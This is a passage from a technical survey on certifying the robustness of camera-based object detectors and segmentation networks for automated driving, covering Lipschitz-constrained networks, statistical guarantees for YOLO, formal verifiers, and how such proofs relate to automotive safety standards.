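They report that the constrained detectors withstood attacks better on the runway and road datasets while largely keeping their accuracy on clean images. When they combined the constraint with adversarial training and tested on everyday photographs with attacks not used in training, LipSSD's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was up to 15 points higher than that of an SSD trained in the same way. The constraint therefore seems to add robustness beyond what adversarial training provides.

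LipSSD still has no certificate. Lébé and colleagues leave the part that predicts box offsets unconstrained, because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous quantities. A small change in the image could therefore move a box a long way. The constrained class scores could support a partial proof, which would cover an object's class but not its location. If the Lipschitz constant of the whole classification branch were 3, and an object's class led the background class by more than 8.5 at some anchor, no change to the image with a Euclidean length of at most 2 could reverse that order.

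A Euclidean limit also suits some perturbations much better than others. A perturbation of length 2, which Lébé and colleagues use in one of their attacks, can take four colour values from zero to full brightness. Spread evenly over a 300×300 colour image, the same length changes brightness by only 0.0038, or about one grey level. A Lipschitz certificate would therefore be of little use for shadows or changes in exposure, for which IoUCert's proofs cover far larger changes.

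### Probabilistic verification of an unchanged YOLO

A manufacturer that doesn't want to retrain its detector could use a statistical guarantee instead. Liu and colleagues applied their statistical method to unchanged medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. They estimate that bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO network that takes 640×640-pixel images.

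The method samples altered images and runs the detector on them. The first 30,000 samples show roughly how much each output varies. Another 5,000 determine how far to widen those ranges so that, with high confidence, they contain the outputs for at least 99% of altered images. The solver then searches the ranges for an output that would make NMS lose the object. If it finds one, the program uses further samples to estimate how close the network can come to producing that output, removes the unreachable region, and repeats the search.

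With one such refinement, 37,000 samples are enough to state with 98% confidence that the detector misses the object in at most 2% of altered images. An older sampling method would need more than 11 million samples for the same guarantee. The guarantee applies to the original detector, whereas randomised smoothing certifies a modified detector that combines the results for many noisy copies of each image.

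Liu and colleagues tested 100 everyday photographs containing more than 520 objects, with noise of up to 1/255 or 2/255. They checked the results with a million random perturbations. Depending on the model and the noise level, 98.6% to 100% of the verified detections held under all of them. The rest failed at least once, which this kind of guarantee allows.

The guarantee is weaker than a formal proof because it permits failures. If a camera took ten images per second with independent noise, a 2% limit would allow an object to disappear once every five seconds on average. The guarantee itself may also be wrong in up to 2% of cases, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

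Third, the most serious limitation is that the results depend on the assumed distribution of the perturbations. Liu and colleagues mainly use independent uniform noise on every colour value. A 640×640 image has 1.2 million such values, so the random changes almost cancel out on average. With noise of up to 2/255, the average brightness typically changes by about 0.000004, roughly 2,000 times less than the perturbation set allows. Uniform darkening by 2/255 is therefore in the set but will practically never appear in the samples, and neither will the patterns that an attack would find. A formal proof for the same set would cover all of these perturbations.

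The mathematics works for any distribution a program can sample from, so an engineer could draw random changes in brightness or contrast instead of noise. When only one quantity varies, a few thousand samples cover its range densely, and the result would be much more convincing than one for noise. It would still depend on how well the chosen distribution matches the light on real roads.

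## Training segmentation networks with certificates

A segmentation network has no boxes to decode or duplicates to delete, so it can be trained with a classifier's certified loss almost unchanged. The difficulty is size, because the network classifies every pixel of a large image. Most published proofs are for small networks trained in the ordinary way. The fastest certificates for road scenes come from limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, not from bound propagation.

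### An interval loss for every pixel

A segmentation network needs the same margin limits that Kaulen and colleagues compute with interval bound propagation (IBP), but for every pixel instead of once per image. If m(p, k) is the lower limit on z(p, y) − z(p, k), the loss for an image with P pixels could be

(1/P) · Σ ln(1 + Σ exp(−m(p, k))),

where the outer sum runs over the pixels and the inner one over the wrong classes. Many segmentation networks end with a 1×1 convolution, so the program can subtract the class weights before it computes the intervals, as in classifier training. If bilinear upsampling follows, each margin in the enlarged map is a weighted average of margins in the small map, and the same average of the lower limits is a valid lower limit.

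This loss is never smaller than the worst average loss over the perturbation set, but it can be much larger, because it uses the worst image for each pixel separately. Suppose a brightness change b, between −0.1 and 0.1, gives two pixels margins of 0.05 + b and 0.05 − b. Either margin can become negative, but not both at once, and the loss penalises both as if they could. Pixels along the border between two classes would probably contribute most of the loss, since their margins are small even on the unaltered image.

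IBP training can fit in memory at driving resolution. Each layer's values must be stored until the gradients are computed. For an image of 1024×2048 pixels, a layer with 64 channels has 134 million values, which need 0.54 gigabytes at four bytes each. IBP also stores a lower and an upper limit for every value, so the layer needs 1.6 gigabytes in total. A network might have four such layers at full resolution and four at each lower resolution, with the number of channels doubling each time the height and width halve. Each resolution then needs half as much memory as the one above it, and the total stays below 13 gigabytes per image. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes could hold six images, and training on crops would allow more.

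Linear relaxation needs far more memory. CROWN expresses each margin as a formula in the input values. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so there are 18 margins per pixel and 38 million per image. If every formula covers all 6.3 million colour values, the coefficients take up almost a million gigabytes. A receptive field of 23 pixels would reduce this to about 240 gigabytes. A program could compute the formulas in batches, but doing so at every training step would be very slow.

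There seems to be no published segmentation network trained with an interval loss. The size of the images and the depth of the networks used for street scenes are likely obstacles.

### What verifiers have proved about segmentation networks

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every output the network can produce over the perturbation set, to segmentation. It added support for transposed convolutions and for dilated convolutions, which spread a kernel's weights apart to cover a larger area. The tests included M2NIST, a set of 64×84-pixel images with up to three handwritten digits each.

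Such tools narrow the range of an uncertain ReLU by solving linear programmes, which can take up most of the running time. The relaxed method lets the user choose what percentage of these programmes to solve and uses looser ranges where it skips them. The proofs remain sound, but the tool may leave more pixels undecided.

Their main finding for designers is that networks with average pooling, transposed convolutions for upsampling and as few ReLU layers as possible had a high IoU, withstood attacks better and were easier to verify. This agrees with the later comparison of pooling layers in runway detectors.

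A full analysis is hard even on images this small. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, part of the documentation for the verification tool NNV, calls it "extremely expensive" and recommends the relaxed method or probabilistic guarantees. Its M2NIST example uses noise of 0.005, slightly more than one grey level.

*Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson, 2023) proposed eight segmentation networks for the verification competition. Three segment single digits in 28×28-pixel images and five work on M2NIST. The M2NIST networks classify 96.6% to 98.0% of pixels correctly, but their mean IoU ranges from 0.62 to 0.83. Most pixels are black background, so a network can misclassify many digit pixels and still have high pixel accuracy.

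The sample results cover a very small set of perturbations, which darken between one and five bright pixels by at most one grey level. For 100 images of single digits, the tool proved that an average of more than 99.98% of pixels keep their class.

Pal and colleagues also measure how far mean IoU can fall. A few pixels misclassified as a new class lower it far more than they lower pixel accuracy, as their worked example shows. In a 4×4 image, three pixels belong to the digit 1 and thirteen to the background. If two background pixels are misclassified as the digit 7, 87.5% of pixels are still right. But the IoU is 1 for the digit 1, 11/13 for the background and 0 for the digit 7, which isn't in the image, so the mean drops to 0.62.

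The largest segmentation network with formal proofs seems to be Boeing's runway U-Net, which Cohen and colleagues compared with their box detector. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) describes the network, which has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements. The system shrinks camera images from 4000×3096 pixels to 112×112 greyscale pixels. The network outputs one map for each of 16 key points on the runway, and the highest value in a map marks the point's position. The property requires all 16 positions to stay exactly the same. Each map has 12,544 pixels, so the verifier must prove about 200,000 inequalities.

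Kouvaros and colleagues extended a complete verifier called VENUS to handle this network. It computes intervals first, because they take little time, and uses tighter methods only for ReLUs that the intervals leave unstable. They tested 20 images, with a limit of three hours for each problem:

| Change to the image | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
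| Brightness, up to 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness, up to 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, up to 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise, up to 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise, up to 10⁻³ | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The noise tests include no levels between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³, so the largest noise level the verifier could handle may be thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁸. The verifier decided every case under brightness and contrast changes, as IoUCert almost always did for detectors. Noise limited to a small area was also easier to handle. With noise of 0.01 in squares of size 2 around the key points, the verifier proved every image robust, but with squares of size 64 it proved none.

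Segmentation networks used in competitions are smaller still, with fewer than a million parameters, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies conformal inference to segmentation to obtain statistical guarantees. Like the statistical method for YOLO, it sets output ranges from samples. According to *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, earlier probabilistic methods become too conservative as the number of outputs grows.

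### Fixing the Lipschitz constant by construction

A designer can avoid bound propagation by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, as LipSSD does for part of a detector. Here L is defined using Euclidean (l2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

The bound comes from the individual layers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants:

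L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. The earlier layer (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) stretches every vector by √2, so multiplying the constants of ten copies gives a bound of 32. This bound is exact if all the ReLUs stay on, whereas IBP's intervals grow by a factor of 1,024.

In an ordinary network, however, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million.

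Orthogonal layers solve this problem. Their weight matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, so every length is unchanged and the product stays at exactly 1. Dividing the sum-and-difference layer by √2 makes it orthogonal. It still contains an edge detector, and stacking any number of copies doesn't loosen the bound. To keep the weights orthogonal during training, the program recalculates them from freely adjustable parameters after every update.

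The activation function should preserve lengths too. A ReLU turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3) and discards part of the signal. Sorting the pair instead gives (3, −1), which has the same length. If each of 50 layers passed on only 90% of the difference between two images, about 0.5% would reach the output. The class scores would then be close together, which would make the certificates weak.

The certificate for a pixel depends on its margin M, the gap between its two highest scores. The smallest output change that closes the gap lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, and its length is M/√2. An input change of length epsilon moves the outputs by at most L · epsilon. The predicted class therefore cannot change if epsilon is smaller than

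R = M / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 1.4, R is 0.49. Calculating R requires only one run of the network. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so a confidently wrong prediction stays wrong throughout the radius.

### How the loss trades accuracy for margin

A known Lipschitz constant is of little use if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge them. An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy loss by multiplying all its scores by ten, but a network with L fixed at 1 cannot. The designer chooses the scale instead, by multiplying the scores by a constant τ, called the temperature, before calculating the loss. With two classes, the loss for a correct pixel with margin M is

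ln(1 + exp(−τ·M)),

and for a misclassified pixel M counts as negative.

With τ = 20, a misclassified pixel with a margin of −0.2 has a gradient about 55 times as large as a correctly classified pixel with a margin of 0.2, so training concentrates on correcting errors. With τ = 5, the factor is only 2.7, and training does much more to widen margins that are already positive. Lowering the temperature τ therefore shifts the emphasis of training from accuracy to large certified radii.

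Massena and colleagues use τ = 20 for Cityscapes and τ = 5 for pet photographs and medical images. On a small network for segmenting pets, they show that changing the temperature trades IoU against stability.

### A road-scene network with Lipschitz layers

The network follows DeepLabV3, a convolutional design that combines dilated convolutions of several widths to capture both fine detail and wide context. On the pet photographs, this design had a mean IoU 3.3 points higher than a plain fully convolutional network and 1.9 points higher than a U-Net.

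Several parts of DeepLabV3 needed changes to keep the constant at 1:

- Convolutions have orthogonal weights.
- Where N branches meet, the network divides their sum by N. If it joins them as separate channels instead, it divides by √N.
- Batch normalisation only subtracts the mean and no longer divides by the standard deviation.

Massena and colleagues left out attention, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

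The constraint slows training, but the relative slowdown shrinks as batches grow, because the extra work depends on the number of weights and not on the images. Each step took 2.36 times as long as for the unconstrained network with 30 pet images per batch, and 1.09 times as long with 100. A batch of eight Cityscapes images has 17 times as many pixels as the batch of 30 pet images, which suggests a small overhead for Cityscapes, although that network also has more weights.

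To measure the constraint's effect on accuracy, the same design was trained on Cityscapes with and without it, using a high temperature for the constrained network. Pixel accuracy was 92.07% with the constraint and 94.41% without it. Mean IoU, which weights every class equally, was 51.80% with the constraint and 64.55% without it. This gap of almost 13 points suggests that most of the loss falls on classes with few pixels, such as riders, poles and traffic signs.

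That constrained network's margins were too small to give useful certificates, so they trained another with more weight on margins and certified that one instead. Their tables don't include its clean pixel accuracy on Cityscapes, which must be at least 81.80%, the highest certified figure, but could be well below 92%.

### One budget for all pixels

The radius R treats each pixel separately, but a single perturbation has to change all the pixels it attacks. Massena and colleagues use this to get a much stronger guarantee. The scores for all the pixels form one long output vector, and the Lipschitz constant limits how far the whole vector can move. Changing the class at pixel p takes up at least R(p)² of a total allowance of epsilon². Each pixel's scores are separate entries in the vector, so these amounts add up, and a perturbation can change a set of pixels only if their R(p)² values sum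 to at most epsilon².

If four correctly classified pixels have radii of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.06 could flip any of the first three. Judging each pixel separately therefore guarantees only 25% accuracy. But the squared radii of the flipped pixels can sum to at most 0.06² = 0.0036. The two smallest squared radii sum to 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025, and the third would bring the total to 0.0050. At most two pixels can flip, so the guaranteed accuracy is 50%.

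In general, the program sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squared radii until the budget runs out. This gives the maximum number of pixels that can flip. The same list also gives the minimum size of perturbation needed to flip a given number of pixels. For three of the four pixels, it is √0.0050, or about 0.071.

Consider a 1024×1024 image, which has about a million pixels, where every pixel has a radius of 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 could flip every pixel if each is judged separately, but only 100 of them under the shared budget.

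However, the guarantee covers a number of pixels without identifying which ones. To protect a particular object, the program has to apply the whole budget to that object's pixels alone. A distant pedestrian might cover 1,000 pixels, each with a radius of 0.003. Flipping them all takes a perturbation of length √1000 · 0.003 ≈ 0.095, so one of length 0.1 could in principle erase the pedestrian while lowering the certified accuracy of the whole image by only 0.1 points.

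The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every output change within the limit can result from some input change. But a change that affects one pixel's scores also affects its neighbours'. Massena and colleagues suggest that future work could use receptive fields to tighten the bound.

### Certified accuracy on Cityscapes

They compared their certificates with SegCertify, a randomised smoothing method by Fischer and colleagues. SegCertify certifies a pixel if the network predicts the same class for it in a large enough majority of noisy copies of the image, and otherwise abstains. In this test, the chance of a wrong certificate anywhere in an image was at most 0.1%, and an abstention counted as an error. SegCertify used an unconstrained network trained on noisy images.

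| Method | l2 radius | Runs of the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.1 | 1 | 81.80% | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 60 | 53.48% | 59.8 s |
| SegCertify | 0.1 | 80 | 83.13% | 62.1 s |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.17 | 1 | 77.34% | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 60 | 38.91% | 60.3 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 120 | 84.84% | 63.3 s |

The images are 1024×1024 pixels. The Lipschitz results cover the whole test set, but the SegCertify results cover only 100 images because SegCertify is very slow.

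Massena and colleagues put the speedup at around 600 times. Much of it seems to come from how SegCertify does its statistical tests, not from running the network more often. At a radius of 0.17, doubling the number of runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per run. At that rate, the 120 runs take six of the 63 seconds, and calculations for each pixel take the other 57. Faster code for those calculations might reduce the speedup to about 60 times, but SegCertify would still be too slow for a moving vehicle.

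SegCertify's accuracy was low with 60 runs because it had to use noise of standard deviation 0.4, which makes images much harder to segment. Because it tests a million pixels, it needs extremely strong evidence for each majority. By the usual smoothing formula, a radius of 0.17 with noise of 0.2 requires about 95 runs even if they all agree. Once SegCertify had enough runs, it overtook the Lipschitz network at both radii, by 1.3 and 7.5 points.

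Massena and colleagues tested whether this advantage comes from tighter certificates or from a more accurate network. They applied SegCertify to their own Lipschitz network on 128×128-pixel pet photographs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 runs to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. On Cityscapes it needed only 80 or 120 runs, so its lead there probably comes mostly from the accuracy of the unconstrained network. A later smoothing method, LocalizedLP, uses the fact that each pixel influences only a limited area, but it takes 153,600 runs and 1,204 seconds per image.

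The two certified accuracies also differ in meaning, because SegCertify's guarantee covers specific pixels, while the Lipschitz guarantee covers only how many pixels stay correct under the shared budget. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.17 lowers the Lipschitz figure by 4.46 points, or about 47,000 pixels, and raises the squared budget by 0.0189. If the same network was used at both radii, those pixels have individual radii of only about 0.0006. An accuracy of 77.34% at a radius of 0.17 therefore doesn't rule out that a far smaller perturbation could flip any one of a great many pixels.

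### Pedestrians and other small regions

The weakness is clearest for the class "person", for which Massena and colleagues calculated the lowest IoU that a perturbation could cause. An attack can lower the IoU by making the network miss person pixels or label other pixels as "person". If a person covers 100 pixels and the network finds them all, removing 20 gives an IoU of 80/100, while adding 20 false ones gives 100/120. The program tries every way to split the budget between these two errors and keeps the lowest IoU.

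| l2 radius | Guaranteed IoU for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

At a radius of 0.1, the network provably classifies more than 80% of all pixels correctly, but there is almost no guarantee for people. They cover so few pixels that the budget for the whole image is enough to remove nearly all of them. The IoU is also below 50% before any perturbation, perhaps partly because distant pedestrians are small.

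Results on medical images were similar. Another network segmented polyps, which are growths in the bowel, in 256×256-pixel endoscopy images. At a radius of 0.1, the certificate still allowed it to miss up to 61.2% of polyp pixels on average, and at 0.3 it allowed up to 87.1%.

These are worst cases according to the bound, and actual attacks may do less damage. Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet photographs with three methods designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each image. Accuracy under attack was close to the certified figure at small radii, and the gap grew with the radius. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks failed to find the worst perturbation. Massena and colleagues report no such attacks on Cityscapes, so we don't know how far the figures for people understate the network's real robustness.

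One version of the certificate can run in the vehicle. Certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which exist only for test images, but this version uses the network's predicted labels to calculate how many pixels of a detected object could change class. One A100 data-centre processor could do this for ten images per second. The certificate would not cover a pedestrian whom the network had missed.

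### How large an l2 radius of 0.1 is

A 1024×1024 colour image has 3,145,728 values. If a perturbation of length 0.1 spreads evenly over all of them, each changes by

0.1 / √3,145,728 ≈ 0.000056

on a scale from 0 to 1. This root-mean-square change is about one seventieth of a grey level in an 8-bit image, far too small to see. The same budget could instead change 650 colour values by one full grey level, or a single value by 25 grey levels.

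Rounding alone exceeds this limit. When a camera stores brightness in 256 steps, the rounding error is typically about 0.0011 per value, which adds up to a length of 2.0 for the whole image, or 20 times the certified radius. A uniform brightness change of 0.05, which VENUS proved harmless on 16 of 20 runway images, would have a length of about 89 at this resolution.

Lower resolution helps a little, because the length of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of values. On a 128×128 image, a radius of 0.1 allows each value to change by 0.00045, which is eight times as much as on the Cityscapes images but only about a ninth of a grey level. Covering a brightness change of one grey level at 1024×1024 pixels would require a radius of about 7.

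## Weighing lost accuracy against provability in a road vehicle

Training a detector for verification may make it miss more road users on ordinary frames. In return, it should miss fewer on frames altered in a specified way, and a verifier can prove this for particular images. Whether this makes a vehicle safer depends on how often such alterations occur on the road and which misses lead to injuries.

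### A hypothetical break-even

Suppose an ordinary network misses 1% of road users on ordinary frames and 30% on perturbed ones, meaning frames altered by a change in the perturbation set. A network trained for verification misses 4% and 5%. All four figures are hypothetical. If q is the share of perturbed frames, and every frame shows equally many road users, the verifiable network misses fewer overall when

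0.04 · (1 − q) + 0.05 · q < 0.01 · (1 − q) + 0.30 · q.

This simplifies to q > 3/28, or about 10.7%. If only 1% of frames are perturbed, the verifiable network misses 4.0% of road users and the ordinary one misses 1.3%.

More generally, if verifiable training adds *a* percentage points of misses on ordinary frames and removes *b* points on perturbed ones, the break-even share is *a*/(*a* + *b*). In this example, reducing the added misses on ordinary frames lowers that share more than removing further misses on perturbed ones. Cutting *a* from three points to one lowers it to 3.8%, while removing every miss on perturbed frames lowers it only to 9.1%.

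The 30% has to be the miss rate for alterations that occur on the road. Researchers usually report the rate under attack, which is higher than the rate under real sensor noise. If real noise made the ordinary network miss only 3% of road users, the verifiable network would be worse on both altered and unaltered frames.

### When some misses matter more

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. For sudden events, such as a car cutting in, they calculate

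injuries per hour = events per hour × P(failure) × P(collision after a failure) × P(injury in a collision).

Verifiable training changes only the probability of failure, but the last two factors determine how much each miss matters. Suppose a miss leads to an injury in 2% of cases on ordinary frames and 6% on perturbed ones, perhaps because traffic is faster where the light changes abruptly. The break-even share then falls from 10.7% to 3.8%. Swapping the two injury rates raises it to 26%.

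How much a missed detection affects safety also depends on distance. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to cover 100 metres, so it may still have time to brake if the detector misses a distant pedestrian but finds them a second later. A verifiable network that loses only such early detections would reduce safety less than one would expect from its miss rate.

The result depends most on whether misses persist over several frames. Suppose the vehicle reacts in time unless the detector misses a person in three consecutive frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the ordinary network fails in one in a million ordinary encounters and in 2.7% of perturbed ones. If misses persist, the original percentages still apply. The table gives the share of encounters that would have to be perturbed for the two networks to fail equally often.

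| Misses on ordinary frames | Misses on perturbed frames | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 0.23% |
| Persistent | Persistent | 10.7% |
| Persistent | Independent | 53% |
| Independent | Persistent | 0.025% |

Sensor noise changes with every frame, but a network that can no longer recognise a person in a wheelchair, for example, will probably miss that person in frame after frame. The 53% row may therefore be the closest match for training against noise. Changes in lighting last for many frames, so their break-even is probably 10.7% or less. This is a reason to train against brightness and contrast changes rather than white noise.

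Werling and colleagues treat long-lasting situations, such as following a lorry, separately because the risk in them depends on how often a dangerous failure begins. At ten frames per second, a detector that misses the lorry in 4% of frames misses it in 1,440 frames an hour. Tracking software could bridge these misses if they were isolated, but they would be dangerous if they were grouped into 48 gaps of three seconds each.

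A vehicle with several sensors has fewer failures whichever network it uses. Werling and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If the three fail independently, the chance that the vehicle fails to brake rises linearly with the camera's miss rate, so the break-even share stays at 10.7%. But the break-even share falls to about 1.1% if the lidar and radar normally miss 0.2% and 0.3% of pedestrians, and whatever disturbs the camera also raises the lidar's miss rate to 5%. This is because the camera matters more when another sensor is also missing more pedestrians.

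### Robustness without the proof

A verifiable network can be compared with an adversarially trained network as well as an ordinary one. In De Palma's comparison of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the adversarially trained network had higher standard accuracy and withstood attacks on more images than the network trained with an interval term in its loss. On these two measures, the adversarially trained network would be better no matter how many frames are perturbed, so there is no break-even point.

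The attacks may have missed some of the adversarially trained network's failures, and a verifier could certify that network on almost no images. But if the attack results are roughly right, the training that reduced accuracy provided more knowledge about the resulting network's robustness without making it more robust. The value of this knowledge depends partly on whether a safety assessor gives credit for it.

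### What the automotive standards require

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover most of the evidence for a learned component. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough for software that estimates a battery's charge, but a function that relies on complex sensors, such as pedestrian detection, also needs ISO 21448.

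The last two columns of the table are inferences from what each document covers.

| Document | Hazards covered | Where a robustness proof could count | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, Part 6 | Malfunctioning software and electronics | Checking a network against a written robustness requirement | Showing that the network detects enough road users |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate specification or performance | Showing that a known change, such as dimmer light, causes no failure on particular frames | Conditions outside the perturbation set; cyberattacks |
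| ISO/PAS 8800 | Inadequate outputs and errors of AI elements | Supporting one claim in a wider safety argument | Replacing that argument |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) is the software part of ISO 26262. It covers verifying software units, but not how well a system performs when nothing malfunctions. The rigour required depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

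*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement. That edition lists formal verification as one of eight methods for verifying a software unit, alongside inspection and static code analysis. It grades each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral, depending on the ASIL, so listing a method does not make it compulsory. For a neural network, formal verification would mean proving that the trained model satisfies a "partial specification". An engineer can specify, for example, that slightly dimming an image must not make the detector miss a pedestrian it would otherwise detect, even though nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like.

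*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) gives code inspection and conventional code coverage as examples of the standard's other methods that suit neural networks poorly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* points out that engineers must carefully assess every failure on a test set, whatever the ASIL, yet a trained network almost always fails some tests. Werling and colleagues therefore think that fixing every error that comes to light is an unsuitable approach for perception. They say that no current system could detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre.

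ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with such performance failures. If a detector loses a pedestrian because the light is dim, the hazard falls under this standard even if the software ran as designed. A brightness proof is most relevant here. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a patch certificate could count as evidence about dirt on the lens, but presumably not about a sticker that an attacker designed to fool the network.

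ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends the other two documents to AI. According to its introduction, applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or product. Each project therefore needs its own assurance argument, which connects the evidence to the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. The headings cover categories of evidence, component testing, and retraining, but none mentions formal verification. An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists "robust learning" among the training measures, and certified training would seem to fit there.

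None of the three documents appears to require formal verification of a neural network. A manufacturer can include a proof in its assurance argument but must explain why the perturbation set matters for safety.

The proof must also apply to the network that the vehicle runs. Engineers often round the weights to fewer digits to make a network run faster on the vehicle's processor, and a proof about the original weights does not automatically cover the rounded ones. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 required software test environments to match the target environment as closely as possible, with an analysis of any differences, and a verifier's results need the same care.

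ISO has marked all three documents for revision, so formal verification may have a clearer role in later editions.

### What BMW and the regulators rely on

BMW's framework relies on statistics and redundancy. In the example with three sensors, Werling and colleagues suppose that the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that the vehicle fails to brake. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete vehicle, without using knowledge of its design, would require about 100,000 successful stops. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and the framework includes a separate analysis of common causes.

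The vehicle must also cause fewer injuries at each level of severity than human drivers do, with an added safety factor. For illustration, the human rate is assumed to be 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours. To relate a proof that small pixel changes are harmless to such a rate, somebody must estimate how often the changes occur and how often they would otherwise cause a collision.

Werling and colleagues also argue that ISO/PAS 8800 is written as if engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component, and that ISO 21448 is vague about how to do this. Without such targets, nobody can judge whether a three-point loss of accuracy is acceptable.

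Regulators adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that manufacturers must provide evidence of "no unreasonable risk" and monitor performance continuously. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027. Neither article mentions formal verification.

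China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards that will add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, as Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports. The standards could require a robustness test or even a proof, but the ministry has not announced either requirement.

No carmaker or supplier seems to have announced in 2025 or 2026 that it uses formal proofs to release a perception network.

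### Is the proof worth the lost accuracy?

The best argument for accepting lower accuracy is that a proof covers a whole perturbation set. Testing at ten brightness levels leaves the levels between them unchecked, while a proof over the full range covers them all. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) argue in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* that self-driving vehicles need complete verification before use, because an overlooked corner case may be catastrophic.

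When only one quantity varies, dense sampling takes little compute and narrows the gap between sampling and proof. A proof has a much greater advantage for white noise, but certified training has also lowered accuracy most for noise.

Proofs on individual frames also don't cover the variety of road scenes. Suppose a verifier proves a detector robust on all of 1,000 randomly chosen frames. By BMW's formula, the chance that it is not robust on the next frame would still be about 0.1%. Lowering that estimate to 0.001% would take about 100,000 frames. Verifying the small runway detector against moderate brightness changes took an average of 20 seconds per frame, and at that rate 100,000 frames would take 23 days on one machine. That is feasible, but the frames in that experiment were only 64×64 pixels.

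Another benefit of verification is that its evidence is repeatable. An outside assessor who runs the same verifier on the same network and frames should reach the same verdict, unless the verifier times out on one machine. Driving tests depend on traffic and weather that nobody can reproduce exactly. Tests on recorded frames are just as repeatable as verification, however, so the advantage over ordinary software tests is small. The verifier may also contain errors, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software tools that developers use.

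Verifiable training helps most when a manufacturer retrains often. Every update invalidates the old proofs, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on revalidation and reapproval after retraining. If verification takes a few days, the manufacturer can require it before every release. A sudden drop in the share of inputs proved robust could then mean that the network has become less robust, which a fixed set of test images might miss, or only that the bounds have become looser. Engineers would need adversarial attacks or further tests to find the cause.

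The main objection is that the proofs cover too little of what causes accidents. For the Lipschitz network on Cityscapes, the certified change averaged only about a seventieth of a grey level per colour value. Brightness proofs for runway detectors cover far larger changes, so the objection is weaker for lighting than for noise. It applies fully to heavy rain, snow on the lens, and an overturned trailer unlike anything in the training data, because no current perturbation set describes these well.

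Supporters of verification can reply that no single piece of evidence covers every hazard, and that manufacturers can restrict the conditions in which the vehicle drives itself. The traffic-jam system Werling and colleagues use as an example does not operate in rain or at construction sites. Within such limits, lighting and sensor noise make up a larger share of the remaining hazards. This argument is weaker for a robotaxi expected to work in most weather.

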